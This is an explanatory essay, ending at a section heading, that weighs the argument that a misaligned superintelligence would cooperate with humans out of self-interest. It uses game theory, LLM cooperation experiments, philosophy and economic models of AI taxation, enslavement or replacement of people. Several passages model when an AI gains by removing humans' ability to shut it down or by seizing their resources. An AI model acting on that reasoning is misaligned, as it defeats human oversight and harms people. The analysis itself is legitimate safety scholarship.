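# The argument that a superintelligence would rationally choose to cooperate with humans

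## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Defenders of the argument claim that even a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from what humans want, would deal fairly with humans, because any sufficiently intelligent agent gains more from cooperating than from fighting. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, or than humanity as a whole, at nearly every task. The argument draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It responds to the fear, shared by many AI researchers, that a superintelligence could turn out misaligned and would push people aside to pursue its goals.

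If the argument is right, a good deal of the worry about AI goals is misplaced. Engineers would not have to succeed in giving a machine good values, because self-interest would lead it to cooperate anyway. The argument therefore matters most in the hardest case, where a misaligned AI gives human welfare no weight. An AI might also spare humans because it cares about them, but that possibility rests on different grounds and is not evidence for or against the argument from self-interest.

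Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Cooperation yields more for both sides than conflict does.
2. Rational agents see this and act on it.
3. A superintelligence would be highly rational.
4. So a superintelligence would cooperate with humans.

The third step is the easiest to accept. "Rational" here only means that an agent picks the actions that best serve its goals, whatever they are, and an AI that did this badly would hardly be a superintelligence. The argument depends mainly on the first two steps, and the best-known game in the field already poses a problem for the connection between them.

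### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that researchers most often use, a player's points are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. So in a single round the first premise is true, because both players would gain from cooperating, but the second is false, because both can see this and still defect.

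Repetition changes this. Suppose the same two players meet round after round, and each follows a harsh rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Let *w* be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with the present one. It combines patience with the chance that there will be a next round at all. Permanent cooperation is worth

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*).

A betrayal brings 5 points once and then 1 point in every later round, which is worth

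5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*).

Cooperating is at least as good as betraying when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, which simplifies to

*w* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

If the future has a weight of 0.9, staying loyal is worth 30 points and betrayal 14. At a weight of 0.25, staying loyal is worth 4 points and betrayal about 5.3. A purely selfish player will therefore stay loyal to a partner if the future has enough weight.

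This result is valid and central to the argument's appeal, but it is easy to overstate. The calculation shows only that cooperation can hold. Two players who each expect the other to defect forever have no reason to cooperate, however patient they are. Cooperation also fails between rational players who know which round is last. Nobody can punish a betrayal in that round, so both players defect. They then have nothing to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Finally, the threshold depends on the 1 in the denominator, which is the betrayer's payoff after cooperation ends. That payoff may be higher for a player far stronger than its partner.

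The popular lesson that cooperating is smart owes more to two computer tournaments than to this algebra. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs that would play the repeated game against one another. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recount in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* that the first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63, and that Anatol Rapoport's "tit for tat" won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it never defected first, it retaliated, it forgave, it did not try to outscore its opponent, and it was simple enough to understand. In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton applied the idea to living things, arguing that reciprocity can get started in an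 asocial world and resist invasion once established. Their examples ran from bacteria to primates, which should give defenders of the argument some pause, because if bacteria can cooperate this way, the structure of the game sustains cooperation and intelligence may have little to do with it.

Knight and colleagues also got the original Fortran code running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the replays. But players in that field cooperated unusually often, 75% of the time, partly because many entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament and wrote programs to cooperate with it. When the researchers put the old entries into a field of 272 strategies, strategies that computers had optimised through training took most of the top places, and the best original entry came 16th. The new leaders cooperated well with one another but not with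 lower-ranked opponents. Knight and colleagues attribute part of the leaders' success to exploiting weaker strategies, which makes this precedent less reassuring for humans than the one people usually take from Axelrod.

### Three versions and some of their defenders

In one version of the argument, a superintelligence would interact with humans repeatedly and would cooperate because they could punish betrayal later. In a second, it would cooperate for the gains from trade, since even an AI better than humans at everything could profit from leaving some work to them. A third version is based on agreement between agents that reason similarly. The entry on the prisoner's dilemma at LessWrong (2020), a forum for debate about rationality and AI, describes agents that can agree to cooperate even in a single game, because they follow decision theories on which similar reasoners can expect to make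 the same choice.

In public, people usually mix the versions together. The most famous person associated with the argument may be Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. He had earlier predicted a grim future under intelligent machines, but he had changed his position by June 2015, when he told a technology conference in Austin, "If they're smarter than us then they'll realise they need us" (quoted in ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*). Fortune (2015) reported from the same talk that he expected things to turn out very well for humans, who hundreds of years from now would live somewhat as dogs do today. Only the part about need is an argument from self-interest, and in the reported remarks Wozniak did not say what the machines would need people for. The comparison with pets suggests fondness rather than self-interest, since that is mostly why people feed their dogs.

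The essayist Oliver Kornetzke (2026) gave a fuller statement of the argument in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, published in September. He shares the general fear of the technology but objects to the jump from "vastly more intelligent than us" to "therefore it may eventually exterminate us". He argues that an AI that came to see humans as a threat could negotiate, deter, withdraw, or rearrange matters so that the conflict disappears. The Solar System is full of matter and energy in places where nobody lives, so a war with eight billion people over one planet looks like a poor use of effort. Cooperation also does not require affection. Plants and soil fungi have traded nutrients for hundreds of millions of years because the exchange benefits both.

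Kornetzke's best point is that, to be consistent, anyone who imagines an AI inventing ways to defeat every government should also imagine it inventing ways to avoid the conflict. Still, the essay's alternatives to extermination include manipulating people and becoming impossible for them to control, which is hardly fair to them. The empty Solar System gives an AI a reason to expand beyond Earth, but that is a reason to leave Earth alone only if the AI would lose more than it gained by taking the planet.

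Others have developed the biological comparison further in online debates. They argue that humans could wipe out bees but have a selfish reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. The conclusion is that a misaligned AI would most likely treat humans in one of these ways. The obvious objection is that a superintelligence could exterminate humans much more easily than humans could exterminate jellyfish. Defenders answer that greater ability makes every course of action easier, including avoidance and cooperation, so ability alone is no reason to expect extermination.

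That answer is fair, but it depends entirely on relative costs that nobody has estimated. It also uses the word "cooperation" loosely. Of the three animals, only the bee has anything like a bargain with humans. The other two survive because they are not in the way, and the defenders concede that human indifference has been ruinous for many rainforest species.

Under the payoffs above, a player whose partner is certain to cooperate earns 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Cooperating therefore gives up 2 points every round, which is worthwhile only if the partner can retaliate against a defection. This contradicts a shorter defence of the argument, which is that an AI gives up almost nothing by cooperating with someone who already cooperates, so only a foolish AI would throw the benefits away.

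People can be optimistic about AI without making this argument. Of two pioneers of deep learning, Yann LeCun expects AI systems to stay subordinate to people, and Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to build AI that cares for humans. Neither position relies on a self-interested AI striking a bargain with humans.

### Do smarter players cooperate more?

The second and third premises rest on the claim that smarter players cooperate more, which researchers can test, at least at modest levels of intelligence. There is good evidence for a version of this claim in people. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave university students the Raven test, a set of visual puzzles that measures reasoning ability, and later sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them how. Within each group,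 students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money with a series of anonymous partners. After every round there was a 75% chance of another.

Both groups began at similar rates of cooperation, but over the session the rate rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring ones. This was largely because lower-scoring students more often defected right after a round in which both sides had cooperated, taking a small immediate gain and losing larger later ones. The gap disappeared in a game without that temptation. In mixed sessions, cooperation rose over time among both higher and lower scorers and their earnings converged, so the higher scorers do not seem to have been exploiting the others.

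The researchers then cut the chance of another round to 50%. Cooperation was now low in both groups, apart from one unusual session, and Proto and colleagues concluded that the more intelligent students were "not unconditional cooperators". Mutual cooperation paid 48 units, mutual defection 25 and a successful betrayal 50, so the threshold from the earlier formula is (50 − 48) / (50 − 25), or 0.08. The 50% chance of another round was far above this, so even selfish players could have sustained cooperation, which makes it more striking that the more intelligent students mostly failed to do so.

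Those students did not know how clever their partners were, whereas a superintelligence would. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) ran the same game, again with a 75% chance of continuing, but showed some players their own Raven score and an approximate score for their partner. The researchers estimate that players who learned they had outscored their partner opened with cooperation about 12 percentage points less often, and the effect grew with the gap. Their lower-scoring partners earned less in opening rounds as a result, while the higher scorers' own earnings did not change significantly. Lambrecht and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust, with the higher scorers doubting that their partners would understand the game well enough to be worth cooperating with. The sample was small, with 100 people in the prisoner's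 dilemma sessions, and the gaps were a matter of points on a 36-item test. Even so, the direction of the effect is a problem for the argument, which depends on cooperation surviving an enormous and obvious gap in intelligence.

A second kind of test uses AI systems, and the early results looked bad for the argument. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary language models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model played 100 single-round prisoner's dilemmas, and the figures below show how many times it cooperated.

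| Developer | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100 | 96 |

Li and Shirado also had models play a group version over ten rounds, in which each of four players could contribute to a common pot that was then doubled and shared out. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions.

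This does not refute the argument. In game theory, a selfish player does best by defecting in a single round, so o1 was arguably just playing better. In the ten-round game, Li and Shirado deliberately did not announce that there would be more rounds, saying only that future interactions were uncertain. The models therefore had little warning of the later rounds that are supposed to give selfish players a reason to cooperate.

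Newer models behave more as the argument predicts when their input makes clear that the game repeats. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds against scripted partners. Generous partners always rewarded cooperation and were lenient towards defection. Extortionate partners cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating, while making sure it never came out ahead. Overall, the three models cooperated 91% of the time with the generous partners and 18% with the extortionate ones. In a control game where cooperating was plainly best for everyone, they cooperated every time, whereas the previous generation did so only about 60% of the time. So these systems can reciprocate, and seem to be getting better at it.

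The last round is more revealing, because the partner can no longer respond. Against generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise varied. Only GPT-5.2 played as a selfish reasoner should, and the argument has to rely on how a selfish reasoner behaves.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found the same split on a much larger scale, testing 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and then never in the tenth. Measures of strategic skill varied much less across models. The company that trained a model predicted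 its cooperation rate better than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. If intelligence pushed agents toward cooperation, two families of improving models should not have moved in opposite directions. Affonso attributes the differences to training. If so, they reflect what developers instilled rather than what rational agents discover for themselves.

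In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) placed ten copies of a model in a shared environment where each needed information the others held. Sending information carried no penalty, and the instructions told every copy to maximise the group's total revenue. Across eight models, general capability did not predict success (the correlation was 0.16, far from significant with so few models). OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When every request was answered automatically, o3 reached 95%, so its copies were able to do the work but had been withholding information from one another for no gain.

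This seems to weaken the defence that an AI gives up almost nothing by cooperating. A selfish agent in that environment has no reason to refuse help, but it has no reason to give it either. Yadav and colleagues found that a small payment for sharing was enough to get several of the reluctant models to help.

In all of these experiments, with people and with machines, the players had roughly equal power. A student with a top Raven score had the same two choices and payoffs as a low-scoring partner. No player could seize the other's points, change the rules or stop the other from retaliating in the next round.

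## Does cooperation stay rational when one side is far stronger?

Now suppose that one player is strong enough to do those things. The payoffs are the same as before, except that the victim can no longer retaliate and hold the betrayer to 1 point a round. Instead the betrayer keeps what it seized and collects *V* points from it in every later round. Betrayal is now worth

5 + *Vw* + *Vw*² + … = 5 + *Vw* / (1 − *w*).

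Cooperation is still worth 3 / (1 − *w*), so it is at least as good as betrayal when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *Vw*. For any *V* below 5, that simplifies to

*w* ≥ 2 / (5 − *V*).

If *V* is 1, the threshold is 1/2, as before. If *V* is 2, it rises to 2/3. Once *V* reaches 3, the player would need to give the next round a weight of 1 or more. That weight is always below 1, so no amount of patience is enough.

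| *V* | Smallest weight at which cooperation pays | Value of betrayal at *w* = 0.9 (cooperation is worth 30) | Value of betrayal at *w* = 0.99 (cooperation is worth 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 14 | 104 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 23 | 203 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 27.5 | 252.5 |
| 3 | none | 32 | 302 |
| 4 | none | 41 | 401 |

In the bottom row, patience increases the advantage of betrayal. Betrayal is ahead by 11 points at a weight of 0.9 and by 101 at a weight of 0.99, because a more patient player cares more about the extra point it will collect in every future round.

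These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody knows what *V* would be for a real superintelligence, and it could be low if the AI needed people to run what it had seized. But the algebra shows that the two sides should be arguing about whether an AI would earn more from human resources by taking them or by dealing with their owners.

A more patient AI also has more reason to choose conflict in a model from *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026). The AI earns a steady reward at each step, humans have a fixed chance of shutting it down at each step, and the AI can give up some reward once to remove human control for good. If the AI values the next step's reward at 0.99 times the current one's and the chance of shutdown is 1%, staying under human control is worth about 50 steps' reward. Taking control is worth 99 steps'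 reward minus the amount given up, so the AI does better by taking control unless that amount is more than about 49 steps' reward. If it values the next step's reward at only 0.9 times the current one's, with the same chance of shutdown, staying is worth about 9.2 and taking control 9, so the AI would stay under human control even if it could take over without giving up any reward.

Saklakov's model assumes that takeovers never fail, that the AI earns just as much afterwards without human help, and that humans shut it down at the same rate however well it behaves, so it cannot make itself safer by cooperating. These assumptions favour conflict, but the model still shows, as the ordinary repeated game does not, that the ability to punish an AI gives it a reason to remove that ability if it can, as well as a reason to behave. Saklakov adds that if an AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover,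 humans who know this will try to shut it down first, and no stable peace is possible.

### Hobbes and Hume on equality

Philosophers noticed long before game theory that cooperation among selfish people depends on rough equality. Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that although some people are stronger or quicker-witted than others, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret plotting or by joining forces with others. Because everyone is vulnerable, even the strong have a selfish reason to want peace. A superintelligence that no human conspiracy could hurt would not have that reason.

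A century later David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, imagined the opposite case, in which rational creatures lived among humans but were too weak in body and mind ever to resist or to make humans feel their resentment. Hume thought that humanity would oblige people to treat such creatures gently, but that justice would place no restraint on people. The creatures could own nothing against human wishes: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." *Hume on Resentment* (1980) points out that this condition was new to Hume's theory. His earlier *Treatise* had traced justice to moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness, while the *Enquiry* also set a limit on inequality, measured by the ability to make others feel one's resentment.

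Compared with a superintelligence, humans would be the weak creatures in Hume's account. Hume says the strong treat such creatures gently out of compassion, which an AI that gives human welfare no weight does not have. The AI would also have no self-interested reason to be gentle, because the stronger party suffers no inconvenience from taking what it likes.

Hume thought that humans are plainly so much stronger than animals that justice doesn't constrain how we treat them. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted Europeans to imagine the same was true in that case, and to abandon humanity as well as justice. But he believed that although men could always hold women down by force if they stayed united, women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance and share in their rights. He greatly overestimated how often eighteenth-century women managed this,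 but he was right that a weaker party can have leverage without force if the strong are divided and want something from it.

### The last round

The usual fix for the problem of a known last round is to make the ending uncertain. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this fix fails once one side is powerful enough to betray the other without any realistic chance of retaliation. The game is then effectively in its last round, even if the two sides go on meeting for centuries, and the stronger side can choose when that round comes.

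Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is the treaties between European powers and Native Americans. Once the tribes could no longer resist, Europeans broke some of these treaties and drove tribes off land that the treaties had guaranteed. In principle, a reputation for treachery might have lost the Europeans future deals with others. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that whatever losses the Europeans expected were evidently too small to stop them, and that none of these countries had a spotless reputation to lose.

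Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that Europeans mostly kept some of their deals with tribes, that some of those tribes still exist, and that many rulers in history generously rewarded foreign supporters they no longer needed. People often cooperate even when nobody can punish them for refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to evolved feelings about honour and to cultures that prize it, and they don't expect an AI to share either.

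If they are right that honour explains why some treaties survived, those treaties don't support the argument from self-interest. But they offer examples rather than a count, and some Europeans may have kept their word because it benefited them. The history shows that strong parties sometimes betray weak ones as soon as it is safe, but we can't infer from it how often they do, let alone how often a superintelligence would.

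### Experiments with unequal players

Inequality is easier to study in the laboratory, at least in small doses. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, analysed a repeated game in which each player receives an income every round and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The game multiplies each contribution by that player's productivity and divides the total equally. With two players whose incomes are *e*₁ and *e*₂ and whose productivities are *r*₁ and *r*₂, player 1 has a selfish reason to keep contributing everything only if

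(*w* / 2) × *r*₂*e*₂ ≥ (1 − *r*₁ / 2) × *e*₁.

The left side is what player 1 loses when player 2 stops contributing, and the right side is what player 1 saves by withholding now. If both productivities are 1.6, as in part of the study, the condition becomes *e*₁ ≤ 4*we*₂. A player who receives more than four-fifths of the total income therefore has no selfish reason to cooperate fully, however long the game is likely to last. Hauser and colleagues proved the general result that full cooperation is never sustainable when one player has too large a share, and wrote that reciprocity requires "sufficient leverage".

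They then recruited 436 people online and paired them up for at least 20 rounds under five arrangements. In some pairs one player had three times the income of the other, in some one was more productive (1.9 against 1.3), and in some the players differed in both ways. Cooperation broke down quickly when the richer player was the less productive one, though by the formula full cooperation could not have lasted in those pairs. Surprisingly, pairs did best, better even than equal pairs, when the richer player was also the more productive. Most of the richer players in these pairs gave the same fraction of their income as their partners did.

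*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) tested this in person with more than 1,600 people. In two-player games like Hauser's, people contributed about 70% of their income when the players were equal or the richer one was more productive, but about 55% when the richer one was less productive. The benefit of inequality disappeared in a different game, where the group received a fixed reward only if contributions reached a set total. In that game, unequal incomes reduced the group's earnings whichever player was more productive, perhaps because players disagreed about what split was fair.

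This could give the argument some support, since a superintelligence would presumably be both richer and more productive than humans. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the formula lets the richer player have up to 13 times the poorer one's income, as long as the game is almost certain to continue. But that is still a limit, and an income ratio of three to one is a poor guide to the gap between humanity and a superintelligence. The poorer players were also safe in a way that humans might not be, because they received their income every round whatever happened and their partners could not take it.

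### Thompson's defence

The best defence of the argument starts from extreme inequality. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, revised in June), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, accepts most of the pessimists' assumptions. The AI gives human welfare no weight, wants resources and is far stronger than humans. In the running example, it wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. Thompson then removes humanity's protections one at a time and works out what the AI would do at each stage.

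At the start, humans can still impose sanctions. An AI that wants zinc can buy it or steal it. Stealing is better for the AI if nobody responds, but humans can take the zinc back and fine the AI, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut its internet access, leaving it worse off than if it had bought the zinc. So the AI buys if it expects humans to respond, and it will expect that only if responding leaves humans better off than tolerating the theft. This is ordinary law enforcement, and Thompson relies on it only for a moderately powerful AI.

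Next, the AI is too strong to sanction but has equally strong **rivals**, each with its own territory, and humans can move their production from one to another. If the local AI takes everything, humans leave for a rival that takes less, and its income falls permanently. Its alternative is to skim, taking little enough that people stay. Let *S* be what it gets in the round when it takes everything, *T* what it gets per round from skimming, and *s* what it gets per round once people have left. It skims if

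*w*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 5, *T* = 3 and *s* = *V*, this becomes *w* ≥ 2 / (5 − *V*), the threshold from the start of this section. The protection depends on the AIs not colluding and on some rival being willing to take less. Thompson suggests a rival might have less use for zinc or be more benevolent.

Thompson then considers a lone AI ruling over people who cannot leave, borrowing from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in the country's output. If the AI takes everything, people lose their reason to produce, and there is less to take next year. A patient AI would therefore tax them but leave enough to make work worthwhile. The inequality is the same as before, except that *s* now stands for what the AI can take from a demoralised population. The AI might even bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share,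 if that led people to produce enough more.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because something that can make backup copies of itself has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers favour building AIs that care only about the short term, to stop them seeking power. On Thompson's view, this could backfire by producing an AI that grabs everything at once.

In the worst case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no future tax revenue to protect. Thompson's answer is payment in advance, which he takes from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. Humans produce only what they need to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. The AI can ignore them, or it can pay now for zinc they will make later. It will pay if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as ignoring them. If ignoring them is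 worth 2 and the zinc is worth 3, the AI must value the later period at least 2/3 as much as the present.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, humans cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), welcomed an earlier version of the paper as a rare attempt to model the question formally, but added that no single paper should be treated as conclusive.

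The paper improves on the claim that smart agents cooperate by specifying what the weaker side must be able to do. But its condition about short-sightedness follows from Thompson's assumption that *s* is smaller than *T*, so that an AI that takes everything always earns less afterwards than one that taxes. Enough patience then always protects humans, but without that assumption even a perfectly patient AI could earn more by taking everything, as in the last two rows of the table.

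Avoiding the worst outcome can still leave people badly off. Whether the AI has rivals or is alone, Thompson ranks honest trade as its least profitable option, below even plundering what is left after people have fled or given up. So the AI never trades. It takes part of what people make and gives nothing in return, and in the model only the need to keep people producing limits how much it takes. Thompson argues that a "rational slave-owner" would provide food, healthcare and education where these raised output, and would avoid cruelty that lowered it. By the same reasoning, such an owner would have no motive to feed people too old or too ill ever to work again.

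Payment in advance looks much better for humans, since it gives them the full benefits of trade. But it works only if humans can refuse to produce, and an AI able to enslave people could presumably make refusal very difficult.

### Could the AI replace its taxpayers?

All of these protections except sanctions depend on human output being worth having. An AI could remove humans and replace them with better producers. Olson's autocrats could not do this because their subjects were their only source of labour and taxes, but a superintelligence that could design and build its own machines might have another source.

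The AI in Thompson's model can trade with humans, steal from them, tax them or ignore them, but it cannot take over a mine and run it with robots. One of the paper's central claims is that an AI cannot steal what does not yet exist. This is true of next year's refined zinc, but the AI could seize the ore, land and power stations used to produce it, because those already exist.

In the repeated game, the option of replacing humans with machines can make a patient AI less likely to cooperate. Suppose the AI seizes everything for 5 points, earns nothing for the next ten rounds while it builds machines, and then earns 4 points a round for good. If it gives each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before, this is worth about 18 points, compared with 30 for cooperating. With a weight of 0.99, it is worth about 363, compared with 300 for cooperating. The AI therefore replaces its human partners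 only if it is patient enough, the reverse of what Thompson's model predicts. The figures are invented, but patience generally favors investments that bring a loss now and a higher return later.

Human partner choice is a mild parallel. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* reports that people who can choose their partners consider wealth and productivity as well as willingness to cooperate. A trustworthy person may still lose a partner who can find someone more productive.

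One of Thompson's two partial answers, given in a footnote, is comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at making zinc, its computing power might be worth more on harder problems, so it would leave the zinc to them. This explains why a busy AI would delegate the work, but not why it would choose humans over simple machines. It also leaves out the land, energy and materials that humans use up.

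The other answer, in the conclusion, concerns an AI that needs no human inputs. Thompson argues that it would have little reason to steal, and that if its activities harmed people, for instance through pollution, they could pay it to stop. The greater the harm, the more they would be willing to offer. But an AI that has no use for human labour may still want the land people live on and the energy they use, and it could take both. Offering to pay would not help people much unless they owned something the AI wanted and could not seize.

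## Would a superintelligence gain from trading with humans?

The usual argument that a superintelligence would gain from trading with humans relies on comparative advantage, the idea behind Thompson's suggestion that an AI might leave zinc production to humans. This law, which goes back to the economist David Ricardo, holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Whether both can gain depends only on how much of one good each must give up to make another, so humans might have something to sell to a superintelligence however bad they were at making it.

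Yudkowsky rejects this conclusion in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), but he explains the law with an example. Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Labour for 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Labour for 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total labour without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
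| Total labour with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia spends 8 hours baking 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 hot dogs, which would have taken it 9 hours to make. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hot dogs and saves 20 hours of baking. Both gain from swapping two buns for each hot dog because a hot dog takes Freedonia as much work as 2.25 buns but takes Sylvania only as much as 1.5. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at both jobs, both would still gain from the trade.

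### Trading or taking

The example shows that trade beats self-sufficiency, but it leaves out the possibility that Freedonia could annex Sylvania. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, points out the unstated assumption that both sides own themselves and can choose to be left alone. Ricardo's example was trade in cloth and wine between England and Portugal. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, he would still have wanted to divide the work efficiently, but the fate of the Portuguese would have depended on his preferences.

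A short post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, gives an example in which an AI gains from trading with a person but would gain more by taking the person's energy. The person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI uses 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video. If the AI trades two hamburgers for a video, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy of making one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But if the AI took the 10,000 joules the person was about to use, it could make 500 videos.

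Taking is therefore worth a thousand times as much to the AI as trading. If failure meant losing only the trade, the AI would try to take whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand. (The post gives one in fifty thousand, which seems to ignore the value of the lost trade.) The AI would be more cautious if humans could punish a failed attempt, but comparative advantage doesn't give them that ability.

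Defenders of the argument point out that countries with almost no army trade peacefully with much stronger ones. The post's answer is that no country has an advantage over another close to the one a superintelligence would have over humans. Most of a country's value also lies in its infrastructure and people, which are hard for an invader to capture intact. If a superintelligence mainly wanted land and energy, conquest would destroy much less of what it wanted.

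### A wage to live on

Even if the AI respects property and never steals, trade could leave people unable to survive. In the cat-video example, the AI will give at most 20 joules' worth of hamburgers for a video, because it can make its own for that much energy. Someone who owns a supply of energy still benefits, because they can get up to four hamburgers for the effort of making one. But a person needs 10,000 joules to make a video, so someone who has to buy energy from the AI can't earn enough from one video to make the next.

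In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith makes the best case that wages could stay high. He points out that AI needs computing power and people don't. Suppose an AI can use the same computing power to produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor means giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medical care, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human. Smith argues that cheaper computing would not change this, because a richer economy would keep finding more valuable uses for it.

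Smith acknowledges that this argument works only if something other than energy or land limits the supply of computing. If more energy were enough to make more AI, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Something similar happened to horses. Hay was getting cheaper when cars arrived, but the city land and human labor that horses required had more profitable uses.

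Smith thinks that computing has other bottlenecks, such as the rising cost of chip factories, and that governments would step in before people starved. He also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits. When he republished the essay in 2026, he added that readers could take it as a case for limiting the land and energy that data centres use. His argument is reasonable for the labour market, but with a misaligned superintelligence, those limits would have to constrain the AI itself.

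### The price of sunlight

Perhaps humans would not need to earn their keep if it cost almost nothing to keep them. This is the hope behind Kornetzke's point that the Solar System is full of unused matter and energy, and Yudkowsky's essay is mainly a reply to people who make the same point. He imagines superintelligences surrounding the Sun with collectors to use all its light. Leaving a gap for Earth would cost them the share of sunlight that Earth intercepts. That share is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

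π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / [4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²] ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. Some readers objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, but he gave them to causes he chose. Being able to afford a gift made it easier for him to support those causes, but it doesn't make him want to give money to you.

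Another reader objected that humans would only be asking to keep what they already have. That would matter to most people, but not in itself to an AI that gives human welfare no weight. It could matter indirectly, because it is usually harder to take something than to withhold it. If Earth's sunlight is worth so little to the AI, even a small service or a small threat might be enough to save it. So the estimate refutes the idea that humans are safe merely because the AI would give up little by sparing them, but leaves open whether they could give the AI enough reason to do so.

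Yudkowsky doubts that humans could offer a superintelligence a worthwhile trade. Arnault might get $77 worth of pleasure from a biscuit, but he won't pay $77 for it if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Likewise, a superintelligence would gain from letting humans use Earth's sunlight only if they produced something it valued more than what it could make with the same light.

One reader suggested that an AI could benefit from keeping humans alive, because sparing its makers would be an easy way to show any equals it might one day meet that it doesn't betray those who helped it. Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to doubt this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of their book's online supplement. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he robs people, and AIs could likewise distinguish between how an AI treats humans and how it treats other AIs. AIs might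 also be able to inspect one another's minds, which would make reputation less important.

Defenders reply that AIs will differ greatly in ability, and that the weaker ones would not want to set a precedent for robbing the weak. This seems right, but it would protect humans only if the weaker AIs saw their own position as similar to ours and had enough power for their objections to matter.

### Horses, ants and dogs

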